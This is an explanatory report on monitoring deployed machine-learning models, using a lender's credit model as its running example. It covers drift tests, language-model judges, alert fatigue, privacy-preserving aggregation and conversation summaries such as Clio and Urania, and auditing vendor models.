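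A high overall accuracy estimate can also hide failure on the rarer outcome. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 96% accurate but finds no defaulters. The lender can instead estimate the share of defaulters that the model identifies. In the table, the expected number of defaults before the rise is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.75, or 1.27. The model predicts default only for D, who accounts for 0.75 of the 1.27, or 59%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing methods work poorly on imbalanced data, which are common in medical imaging. It corrects the scores separately for each class to reduce the error on rare classes.

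Experiments confirm that calibration can fail when the data change. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) tested algorithms on industrial data and found that all of them were well calibrated on validation data but much less so on later, drifted data. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, held up best. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) reports that in preliminary experiments on other real data, accuracy estimates were less reliable under concept drift.

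An estimator that keeps updating can follow a gradual shift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this approach fails when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes abruptly. The lender can recalibrate its scores whenever new outcomes arrive, but *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that between updates the lender is only assuming the scores are still calibrated. For a model that predicts default within 12 months, the newest complete outcomes are for predictions made a year ago.

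### Tests that can run every day

The chance of a false alarm grows as the lender repeats a test. If the lender runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on independent data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 79% after 30 days. If the schedule is fixed in advance, the lender can keep the chance for the whole year at or below 5% by dividing that 5% among the reviews, which allows 0.42% for each of twelve monthly reviews. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) divides the allowance in this way, and its monitor raises an alarm only if the current decision has become inadequate by more than a set tolerance. This avoids alarms about changes too small to affect what the lender should do.

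A lender that wants to check continuously, with no end date, can use a sequential test. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) defines the aim as limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Such a test resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The software starts with an imaginary €1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If nothing has changed, the chance that its balance will ever reach €20 is at most one in 20, so a lender that sets the alarm at €20 keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

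Suppose 4% of borrowers default while the model is working normally, and the software bets that the rate has risen to 6%. Each default multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5, and each repayment multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98. If the true rate is still 4%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1:

0.04 × (0.06/0.04) + 0.96 × (0.94/0.96) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

If the default rate really is 6%, the stake typically grows by about 0.45% per loan and reaches €20 after roughly 660 loans. The lender approves about 800 loans a day, so less than a day's loans would be enough, but it might have to wait a year for their outcomes. If the default rate rose only to 4.5%, a bet on 6% would tend to lose money, and the alarm would probably never go off. A poor bet makes real changes harder to detect, but the limit on false alarms still holds if the lender chooses the bet in advance.

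The same approach can monitor inputs, which arrive without delay. One version ranks each new applicant's income among all incomes so far and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. But as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains, observations from after a shift gradually enter the comparison group and make later ones look typical. If the lender started with 40,000 applicants and then attracted 40,000 students, half the comparison group would be students within a month. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* avoids this problem by comparing new data with a fixed reference sample.

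Other sequential tests try to ignore harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it causes an excessive loss of performance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses real outcomes. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower limit for the model's average error in production is clearly higher than an upper limit for its error on the original data.

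Averaging over the model's whole life can delay that alarm. If the error rate is 10% for 11 months and then rises to 20%, the average after the twelfth month is only 10.8%. A lender that tolerates a rise of two percentage points would wait at least 2.75 months after the change for the average to reach 12%, even if it had unlimited data and learned each outcome immediately. Measuring only recent months would detect the change sooner, but each new window adds another chance of a false alarm.

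### Language models as judges

Numerical tests are of little use if the lender has a language model write its refusal letters, because two letters can be worded differently and both be correct. Many companies therefore use another language model as a judge. It receives the letter, the applicant's record and a list of criteria, such as whether the stated reason matches the decision, and returns a score or verdict.

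In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked people and models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (81%). But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages no longer describe a typical judge, but a lender can easily repeat the swap test on its own judge.

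Evidence about models used as judges in production is weak. Of the 50 sources that Naveed and colleagues classed as covering generative AI, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. They conclude that researchers have barely tested how reliable judges are across different models and subjects or under changing conditions, or how often they agree with users and experts. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in the US government's workshops who asked how human annotation should interact with a model acting as a judge, since people cannot label outputs as fast as a large system produces them.

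A judge can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the lender sends 16,000 refusal letters a month and 2% of them, or 320, give a wrong reason. Suppose also that the judge catches 90% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 288 faulty letters and 784 sound ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. In total it flags 6.7% of all letters, more than three times the true error rate.

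The lender can correct that percentage if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction is sensitive to changes in the judge. If an update raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% and the lender did not notice, the formula would give an error rate of about 3.2%, even though the letters were no worse. The lender therefore needs people to check a sample of verdicts after every change to the judge or the model that writes the letters.

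Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a selection of both flagged and unflagged cases. Errors in the unflagged cases take more work to find, because the 32 faulty letters the judge misses, out of 320, are scattered among 14,928 unflagged letters. A random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one on average, so the lender would need a much larger sample or a way to choose letters that are more likely to be wrong, such as those on which two different judges disagree. A judge built on the same model as the writer is a poor choice for that comparison, because it may misread an applicant's record in the same way.

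### How often anyone has tested the monitors

To find out how well these methods work in practice, Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint archive and Google. They found 7,186 results and kept 60 after removing duplicates and screening. They added another 34 by following citations to and from those 60. Of the 94 sources, 37 were academic and 57 were "gray" literature, mostly tool websites and preprints. The review included only sources that showed some connection to real use, so it excluded methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations.

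Sixteen of the sources reported practitioners' experiences. The other 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evidence that the approach or tool works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 came from the gray literature. Some vendors cited other figures instead. Coralogix said more than 4,000 teams used its platform, and Sentry reported that incidents were resolved 20% to 30% faster. Widespread use is evidence that customers find a product worth buying, but it does not show how many faults the product misses. The evaluations that existed mostly measured technical performance, such as detection accuracy and speed, and rarely measured whether monitoring had helped staff or customers.

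The review also recorded who does the work at each of the six stages of monitoring:

| Stage | Mostly done by software | Still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Little | Choosing measures and writing rules; setting baselines and thresholds, with some help from software |
| Observe | Capturing requests and responses | Adding code to collect other signals |
| Detect | Running rules, statistical tests and judge models | Little |
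| Notify | Sending alerts | Reading dashboards and reports |
| Analyse | Little | Reading logs, examining groups of users and tracing causes |
| Respond | Blocking forbidden outputs | Retraining, which some systems automate fully and others only partly |

Software therefore does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still decide what to look for and work out what an alert means, which limits what automation can achieve. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift directly. None covered the whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business, so an alert about scores may not show that the cause is in a data feed.

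The counts cover publications rather than companies, so they could miss a bank that tested its monitors thoroughly but didn't publish the results. The researchers also had to leave out tools whose terms restricted research use. They did not grade the quality of the sources or check vendors' claims. Two people divided the sources between them for data extraction, so some classifications might have differed if both had read everything. These limitations are unlikely to account for finding only nine live evaluations among 78 sources, but they leave the true proportion of tested monitors unknown.

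### Alert fatigue

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Fifteen sources in the review described problems with alert quality and thresholds, including engineers becoming desensitised to alarms. One practitioner told Shergadwala and colleagues that they would be "mad" if they were woken at midnight for drift that turned out not to exist. Another, who had worked on an app that more people opened at weekends, asked how a monitor could distinguish an abnormal change from that weekly pattern. Comparing each Saturday with previous Saturdays would remove that false alarm, but somebody has to know about the pattern and build it into the baseline.

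These accounts show that people dislike false alarms, but they do not measure the effect on behaviour. Hospitals provide better evidence. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found in a review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in electronic prescribing systems. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same patient visit, and that repeated reminders lowered acceptance further.

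Overriding a warning is often the right decision, so the hospital figures don't measure how often doctors were wrong. Engineers also work differently from doctors, who see alerts in the middle of a consultation. Still, the lender's ten false alarms a day would add up to 300 a month. If a real fault occurred once a month, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every real fault.

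Raising the thresholds reduces the number of alarms but delays the detection of real faults. Grouping related alarms reduces the number without that delay. If the credit bureau supplies 30 of the model's features and its feed breaks, the lender needs one alert about the bureau's feed, not 30 about individual features. Naveed and colleagues list this kind of grouping, and deciding which alerts are urgent, among the problems that existing tools have not solved. The lender could also report minor drift weekly and reserve night-time calls for faults already affecting decisions.

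### Automatic retraining and shutdown

The practitioners Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed wanted advice from a monitor, not automatic retraining. One called updating a model without monitoring "too risky" because nobody could be sure the new version worked as intended.

The best argument for automatic action is speed. If a feed breaks at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the model will score about 3,400 applications with bad data. Software could stop the model within seconds. Companies already accept automatic action in generative AI, where filters commonly block a forbidden output before the user sees it. But shutting down a scoring model by mistake affects every applicant, rather than a single answer.

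Whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Suppose stopping the model delays 1,300 applicants by a day, and a real fault would cause 130 wrong decisions in that time. If a wrong decision does as much harm as delaying one applicant by 50 days, leaving a real fault running does as much harm as 6,500 days of delay, five times as much as stopping. The lender should then stop the model if the chance that the fault is real is above 20%. A feed full of blank incomes easily justifies stopping. If only one of 300 monthly drift alarms is real, the chance that any given alarm is correct is about 0.3%, far too low to justify it.

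Automatic retraining is harder to defend, because an alarm does not identify the cause. If a data feed has started sending annual incomes as monthly ones, retraining on the new records fits the model to the error, and the model will be wrong again when someone repairs the feed. If the cause is concept drift, the lender needs recent outcomes to retrain the model, which may be a year away. Retraining also changes what the monitor is measuring. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect drift monitoring. If each retraining also resets the baseline, a slow decline can continue for years without any single comparison looking unusual.

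The practitioners' preference is sensible for retraining but too cautious for obvious data faults. Naveed and colleagues report no controlled comparison of automatic and human responses, but they suggest introducing automation gradually: the software first recommends an action, then carries it out with a person's approval, and acts alone only after its decisions have proved correct. For the lender, that could lead to the following division of work:

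| Finding | What software does at once | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| An income is missing or impossible | Holds that application | How to correct the record |
| Most incomes from one feed are missing | Stops scoring and alerts the operating team | Whether to use the fallback |
| Applicants have changed, with no sign of harm | Adds the change to a weekly report | Whether to investigate |
| Estimated accuracy has fallen | Selects uncertain cases for human review | Whether to restrict the model |
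| Defaults are clearly above the forecast | Trains a candidate model and tests it on loans it has not seen | Whether to release it |

In the last case, the lender can run the candidate model alongside the existing one for a few weeks and compare their scores on the same applicants. Lending decisions would use only the existing model's scores, so a bad candidate model could not harm anyone. Before the lender decides whether to switch, a loan officer could read some of the cases that the two models scored differently.

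## What can be detected without keeping individual records

A loan officer can read individual cases only if the lender has kept them, but most automatic checks need much less data. The population stability index, for example, uses only the share of applicants in each band. The lender could count its 40,000 monthly applicants by income band, delete the monitoring copies of their records and still notice a change in incomes. What else it could notice depends on which totals it calculates, how exact they are and who sees them.

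### Statistical profiles

A statistical profile is a set of summary figures that software calculates where the data already are, so that only the summary leaves. The lender's scoring server could read each application once, update its running figures and send only those figures to the monitoring supplier. TensorFlow Data Validation, which Naveed and colleagues describe as mature enough for large production systems, calculates such statistics and checks them for anomalies.

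Some of these figures are exact. For incomes of €2,000, €3,000 and €4,000, the software stores only the count (3), the sum (9,000) and the sum of the squares (29 million). The average is 9,000/3, or €3,000, and the standard deviation is √(29,000,000/3 − 3,000²), or about €816. Several branches can add their stored figures together and get the same average and standard deviation as they would from pooled records.

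Medians cannot be added up in this way, so software estimates them with a sketch, a small, approximate summary of the data. One common design starts with a buffer of, say, 200 incomes. When the buffer is full, the software sorts it, discards every second income and counts each remaining one as two applicants, and later as four or eight. A few hundred incomes can then represent 40,000, and the estimated median's rank is usually within one or two percentage points of the true median's. The sketch keeps real incomes, however, so it may still contain that of the only applicant in town who earns €90,000 a month.

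Other sketches estimate the number of different items without listing them. The software turns each applicant's device number into a random-looking string of zeros and ones, and stores only the length of the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. A run of ten occurs about once in 1,000 strings, so seeing one suggests roughly 1,000 different devices. Averaging many such estimates reduces the error to a few per cent. If 1,300 applications in a day came from about 50 devices, the lender would suspect fraud.

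The main drawback of a profile is that someone has to choose the questions in advance. Separate counts of ages and approvals would not have shown that approvals fell among applicants under 25. The lender would have needed counts that combined age, credit history and decision to trace that fall to short credit histories. With 20 inputs in ten bands each, counting every pair of inputs takes 19,000 cells, and counting every group of three takes 1.14 million. Many of the cells for groups of three would contain only one or two people. A profile detailed enough to explain most faults is therefore close to a set of individual records.

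To check accuracy without a separate log, the lender can write each score into the borrower's loan file, which it needs anyway until the loan ends. When the borrower repays or defaults, software adds one to that score band's total of repayments or defaults.

### Secure aggregation

Anyone who receives a lender's profile can see how that lender is doing. Several lenders that use the same credit model might want to know whether they are all refusing more young applicants, without showing their own figures to each other or to the supplier. Secure aggregation lets a server add up their figures without revealing anything but the total.

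Three lenders are enough to show how it works. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The sums wrap round at 10,000, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12:

| Lender | Extra refusals | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | + 4,170 + 2,635 | 7,085 |
| B | 150 | − 4,170 + 7,312 | 3,292 |
| C | 90 | − 2,635 − 7,312 | 143 |

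The server adds the three numbers it receives and gets 10,520, which wraps round to 520. This is the true total, because the masks cancel out. The number 7,085 alone gives no information about lender A's true figure, because lender A would have been just as likely to send that number if its figure had been 5.

If lender C's connection fails before it sends its number, its masks stay in the total and make the total useless. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this by having participants give each other pieces of their secret keys beforehand, so that a large enough group of the others can reconstruct the missing masks. For about 1,000 participants who each sent about a million numbers, their protocol needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the data openly.

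The server can no longer identify whose figures are wrong. If lender B starts entering annual incomes where monthly ones are expected, the combined average rises, but nobody can see that B caused it. The total can also reveal a participant's figures. If A and B share theirs with each other, they can subtract them from the total to find C's.

A similar method can measure discrimination without giving the lender anyone's ethnicity. Minority applicants answer 1 and everyone else answers 0. Each applicant's phone splits the answer into two random-looking shares. A 1 might become 7,431 and 2,570, which add up to 10,001, or 1 if the count wraps round at 10,000. The lender receives one share and an independent body receives the other. Each adds up its shares for the approved applicants, and combining the two sums gives the number of approved applicants who belong to the minority. The lender would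 need legal advice on whether sending out shares breaches Article 4a's ban on passing such data to others.

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train a model to meet a fairness standard, and how to check an existing one, while people's sensitive traits stayed encrypted. The experiments used research datasets rather than a working lender. Airbnb has used a simpler method to measure bias in its live service. An outside partner looks at guests' photographs and first names, without their account details, and records the race that others would probably perceive. For 2021, the company reported that guests perceived as white booked successfully in 94.1% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. Airbnb's analysts work with anonymised data, so they can measure the gap but cannot use the same data to look up the bookings behind it.

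### Differential privacy

An exact total can expose someone when an observer compares it with an earlier one, as with the branch dashboard that revealed the latest refusal. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the published result, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one person's record. For every set of possible results *E*,

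Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit, and many methods set it to zero. If epsilon is 0.1 and delta is zero, one applicant's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. In the attack on Anna's record, the model's answer was 49 times as likely if she was in the training data as if she wasn't. With a factor of 1.105, an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that she was in the data could raise that estimate only to 1.1%.

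The Laplace mechanism achieves this for counts. The software draws a random number *z*, with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|), and adds it to the true count. Suppose the lender approved 36 people in a small group, or 35 without Anna, and publishes 40. The noise was 4 if Anna was counted and 5 if she was not, and 4 is e^ε times as likely as 5. Because each applicant adds at most one to the count, the sizes of the two possible noise values differ by at most one for any published number, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε.

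The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when epsilon is 0.1. It is the same for a large group as for a small one, but its effect on the approval rate is very different. If the lender already knows each group's size, the noise typically shifts the rate by this many percentage points:

| Applicants in the group | One metric, ε = 0.1 (noise of about 14) | One of 50 metrics sharing ε = 1 (noise of about 71) |
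|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 24 | 118 |

The last column accounts for epsilons adding up. If the lender publishes 50 metrics about the same applicants and wants a total epsilon of 1, each metric gets 0.02, and the standard deviation of the noise grows to √2/0.02, or about 71. The lender does not have to divide epsilon between groups that do not overlap, such as age bands, because each applicant affects only one of them. It can also reduce the noise by accepting a small delta, such as one in 100,000, which allows bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of about 34 on each of the 50 metrics.

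The 7-point fall in approvals among under-25s remains obvious when the noise is 14, because the group has 4,000 applicants a month. For the minority group of 2,000, a 10-point fall is about six standard errors without noise but less than two with the noise added for 50 metrics, so the lender could easily dismiss it as chance. For a group of 60, an approval rate of 60% might appear as 36% or 84% even at the lower noise level. Protecting privacy this way therefore obscures results most for small groups, where unfairness is already hardest to see.

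Counting over a longer period reduces the effect of the noise. If 60 members of a group apply each month, the lender could publish one count a year for all 720, and noise of 14 would shift their approval rate by only about 2 percentage points. But it might then take a year to discover that the model was treating them badly.

Researchers have also tried to detect drift with models that protect the people in their training data. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) used models that recur when trained on many different samples, so that no single record determines the result. A group of these models detected drift without true outcomes. In tests on synthetic and public data, the method did about as well as a standard detector and better than models trained with differential privacy. However, it lacks differential privacy's mathematical limit on privacy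 loss, and its results might differ in a live system.

Some companies would rather measure leakage than guarantee a limit on it in the worst case. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Meta that attacks a model and converts the attack's success into an epsilon. If an attack correctly flags 1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others, epsilon must be at least ln(1%/0.1%), or 2.3. The result depends on the attacker's skill, so a low figure may just mean that nobody has tried a good enough attack. On a standard set of images, one version of an attack gave 2.37, while a version that needed less computation gave only 1.11.

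### Automated summaries of conversations

Counts suit incomes better than conversations. If the lender ran a chatbot for borrowers, it might want to know what they were asking without having staff read their messages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this for its Claude models. Here is how the same steps might work for the lender:

| Step | What the software does | Example |
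|---|---|---|
| Extract | A language model describes each conversation, leaving out private details | "Customer asks to postpone a payment after losing a job" |
| Group | Software turns each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups similar ones | Joins other requests to postpone payments |
| Filter | Software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts | Keeps the group if it passes both minimums |
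| Describe | A model names and summarises the group from a sample of its descriptions | "Requests to delay repayment" |
| Audit | Another model removes summaries that contain private information | Would remove a summary that named an employer |
| Organise | A model arranges the groups under broader headings | Places it under "Difficulty repaying" |

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how easily someone could identify a person or organisation. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the individual descriptions and none of the group summaries. The rating model was correct on 98% of 1,237 test cases. However, the strength of the result for group summaries depends more on the number of summaries than on the number of conversations. At 100 conversations per group, 5,000 conversations would produce about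 50 summaries, and finding no leaks among 50 is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%.

Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects. Running it on 100,000 conversations would have cost about $49 at the prices of the time.

The method works best for problems that recur. Clio showed, for example, that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs, as well as the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. A single case of misuse forms no group, so Clio can miss it, however serious it is.

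Anthropic has let outside researchers design studies with the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers received summaries and counts, never conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

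Suppressing categories below a minimum size does not always hide how many conversations they contain. In an example from Anthropic, a group has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not treat this as a breach of privacy unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

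Anthropic also warns that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst" about users' behaviour. If a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. The lender could reduce this error by always allowing "no problem" as an answer.

Very low rates also need care. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations. Even if the whole sample had been American, that would be only about five conversations, and chance could easily have doubled or halved the number. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 14 would have hidden them.

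Google's Urania applies differential privacy to the same task. It adds noise when choosing the centres of the groups and when measuring their sizes, and drops any group whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. This second model never receives the conversations, so it cannot leak them even if it is faulty.

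Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations. Adding up the epsilons for all the steps gives these results:

| Total epsilon | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

With an epsilon of 5, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the lender's example, yet most topics have already disappeared. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the strictest. The remaining topics could be vague. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, for example, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons,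 but when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the summaries if one sensitive conversation was among the 100 summarized. Their detector had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 200 trials, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. The test used an epsilon of 21, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a billion, so Urania's formal guarantee offers almost no protection at this setting. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so a user who has 50 conversations gets less protection.

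*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images, and that it restricts access to these requests especially tightly. Later researchers have also built on Urania. *SHIP* (2026) compares several systems with strict guarantees and notes that earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time. With separate counts, the lender could learn how many customers were angry and how many asked about late fees, but not how many were angry about late fees.

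Published summaries without a formal privacy guarantee can leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered such details from summaries that a local copy of Clio had made of synthetic medical chats. The Imperial College result is reassuring about the data Anthropic released, but it does not guarantee the privacy of every future release. Urania's guarantee does not depend on how well a model removes names, but its summaries lose much of the detail that makes them useful. In both cases the company still holds the original conversations, at least until it has analysed them.

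### When someone has to see a single case

Totals can show that approvals have fallen, but not why the lender refused a particular applicant. They also cannot reveal a serious fault that has affected only one person so far. Anthropic's practice suggests that totals are not enough. When it uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them.

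Business customers, by contrast, have pushed for AI companies to keep less data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under zero data retention, the AI company analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Despite the name, Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through one of its services until the customers delete them, and it may cache some data for up to 24 hours.

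On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model. The change applied even to organisations with zero-retention agreements, though their terms for other models stayed the same. Anthropic wanted to detect misuse that unfolds over many requests. If a thief steals an employee's password, for example, each request may look ordinary, and only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft.

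OpenAI agreed that it needed to see patterns over time but proposed to find them without reading the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The data stay on the customer's computers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

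Anthropic took a similar step two weeks later. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system, planned with more than 100 customers, that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention until the system was ready. Customers also set their own retention policies, according to The Stack. The system entered public beta on 24 November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

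These systems do store individual records, so "zero retention" now means that the AI company does not hold them in readable form. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. A bank whose password has been stolen would probably welcome this, provided it has staff to handle the alerts. The safeguard is weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert goes to the party responsible. Keeping records in each customer's own cloud may also make it harder to notice misuse spread across many customers, such as the copying campaigns that Anthropic found by comparing accounts.

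### Short retention, sampling and sealed records

The law requires the lender to keep some individual records, but it does not require the monitoring supplier and every analyst to have their own copies. The lender can limit these copies in several ways.

One option is to delete individual records quickly. If the monitoring supplier keeps each record for 30 days and only a profile after that, it holds data on about 40,000 applicants at any time, instead of the 720,000 it would accumulate over 18 months. When an alarm goes off, the software should suspend deletion of the records concerned, since they may otherwise be deleted before anyone examines them. If a fault develops over a year, investigators will have only the profiles to study.

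Sampling reduces the number of people exposed. A random 5% of applications comes to 2,000 a month, enough to estimate the overall approval rate to within about 2 percentage points. Sampling is much less useful for detecting rare faults. If an error affects one applicant in 1,000, or 40 people a month, the sample will contain two of them on average and none in about 13% of months. It will also contain only about three people from the group of 60. The lender could keep every record from small groups instead, but their members would lose more privacy than everyone else.

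A third option is for the lender to keep the full log but encrypt it, splitting the key between, say, the central oversight function and its data-protection officer so that neither can open the records alone. Profiles run every day without anyone seeing an individual case. If approvals fall among the under-25s, the two key holders release a random 100 of that month's 2,080 refusals in the group, and the system records who opened them. If the fault caused 280 of those refusals, about 13 of the 100 cases should show it, which gives an analyst a good chance of spotting that those 13 applicants all have short credit histories.

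Sealing protects applicants from curious employees and from a thief who steals only the encrypted files, but not from a court that orders the lender to open the log or from two key holders who approve every request without reading it. The lender could guard against careless approvals by having internal audit check a few each quarter, and by deleting the sealed records as soon as the law and the model's 12-month forecasts no longer require them.

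## Whether a model can be checked by people who may not see it

The lender controls who can read its own log, but it cannot inspect the credit model's code or the past loans used to train it, because the supplier withholds both. The lender's validator must still judge whether the model is fit to decide 40,000 applications a month.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its model's code, data or methodology from a bank, but the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance. Either the bank's staff or outsiders may validate it. The agencies also expect the bank to monitor the model in use and compare its output with real outcomes. The results can justify an overlay, which is a manual correction such as adding one percentage point to every predicted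 default rate.

SR 11-7 had told banks to require evidence from the vendor about a model's design and testing. The new guidance omits this instruction, so a bank is supposed to understand development data that it may have no right to see. When a model's theory is impractical to evaluate, the agencies suggest alternatives such as benchmarking. The lender could fit a simple model to its own repaid and defaulted loans, then score the same applicants with both models. If the scores differed mostly for people with short credit histories, the validator would know to examine those cases but would not know which model was right.

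### What outcomes can establish

A validator can show that a model is wrong by comparing its predictions with outcomes, without seeing inside it. If the model predicted that 8% of 2,000 borrowers under 25 would default and only 5% did, the gap would be about five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The validator could report that the model overstates young borrowers' risk, and the lender could correct for it.

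She could not say why. Version 3.3 might be treating short credit histories as missed payments, the supplier might have trained it on too few young borrowers, or the economy might have improved. All three could produce the same figures, but each would need a different remedy. An engineer could correct the coding mistake in an afternoon, but collecting new training data might take months.

The lender also has outcomes only for people who received loans. It could test its refusals by lending to a random 200 of the 16,000 applicants it turns down each month, but if 15% defaulted and each lost loan cost the full $8,000, the experiment would cost $240,000 before interest. Records from good years also can't show how the model would behave in a recession. The validator can feed it invented applicants with lower incomes and see how the scores change, but she has no repayments to compare them with.

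Some faults in training data do not show up in the outcomes. If both the supplier and the lender record restructured loans as repaid, the predictions will match the recorded outcomes even though both are wrong. A model may also be accurate even if the supplier obtained some of the old loan records unlawfully.

### Four levels of access

How much more a reviewer can find depends on what the owner lets her use. Here is what each level would add to an inquiry into the fall in approvals among under-25s:

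| Access | What the reviewer receives | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Approval or refusal for any applicant she invents | Shortening the credit history turns some approvals into refusals |
| Scores and explanations ("grey-box") | Exact scores and each input's contribution | How many points a short history costs |
| Internals ("white-box") | Code and weights | The rule that counts a short history as missed payments |
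| Training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Old loans, design notes and test reports | How the rule got there, and whether the supplier knew |

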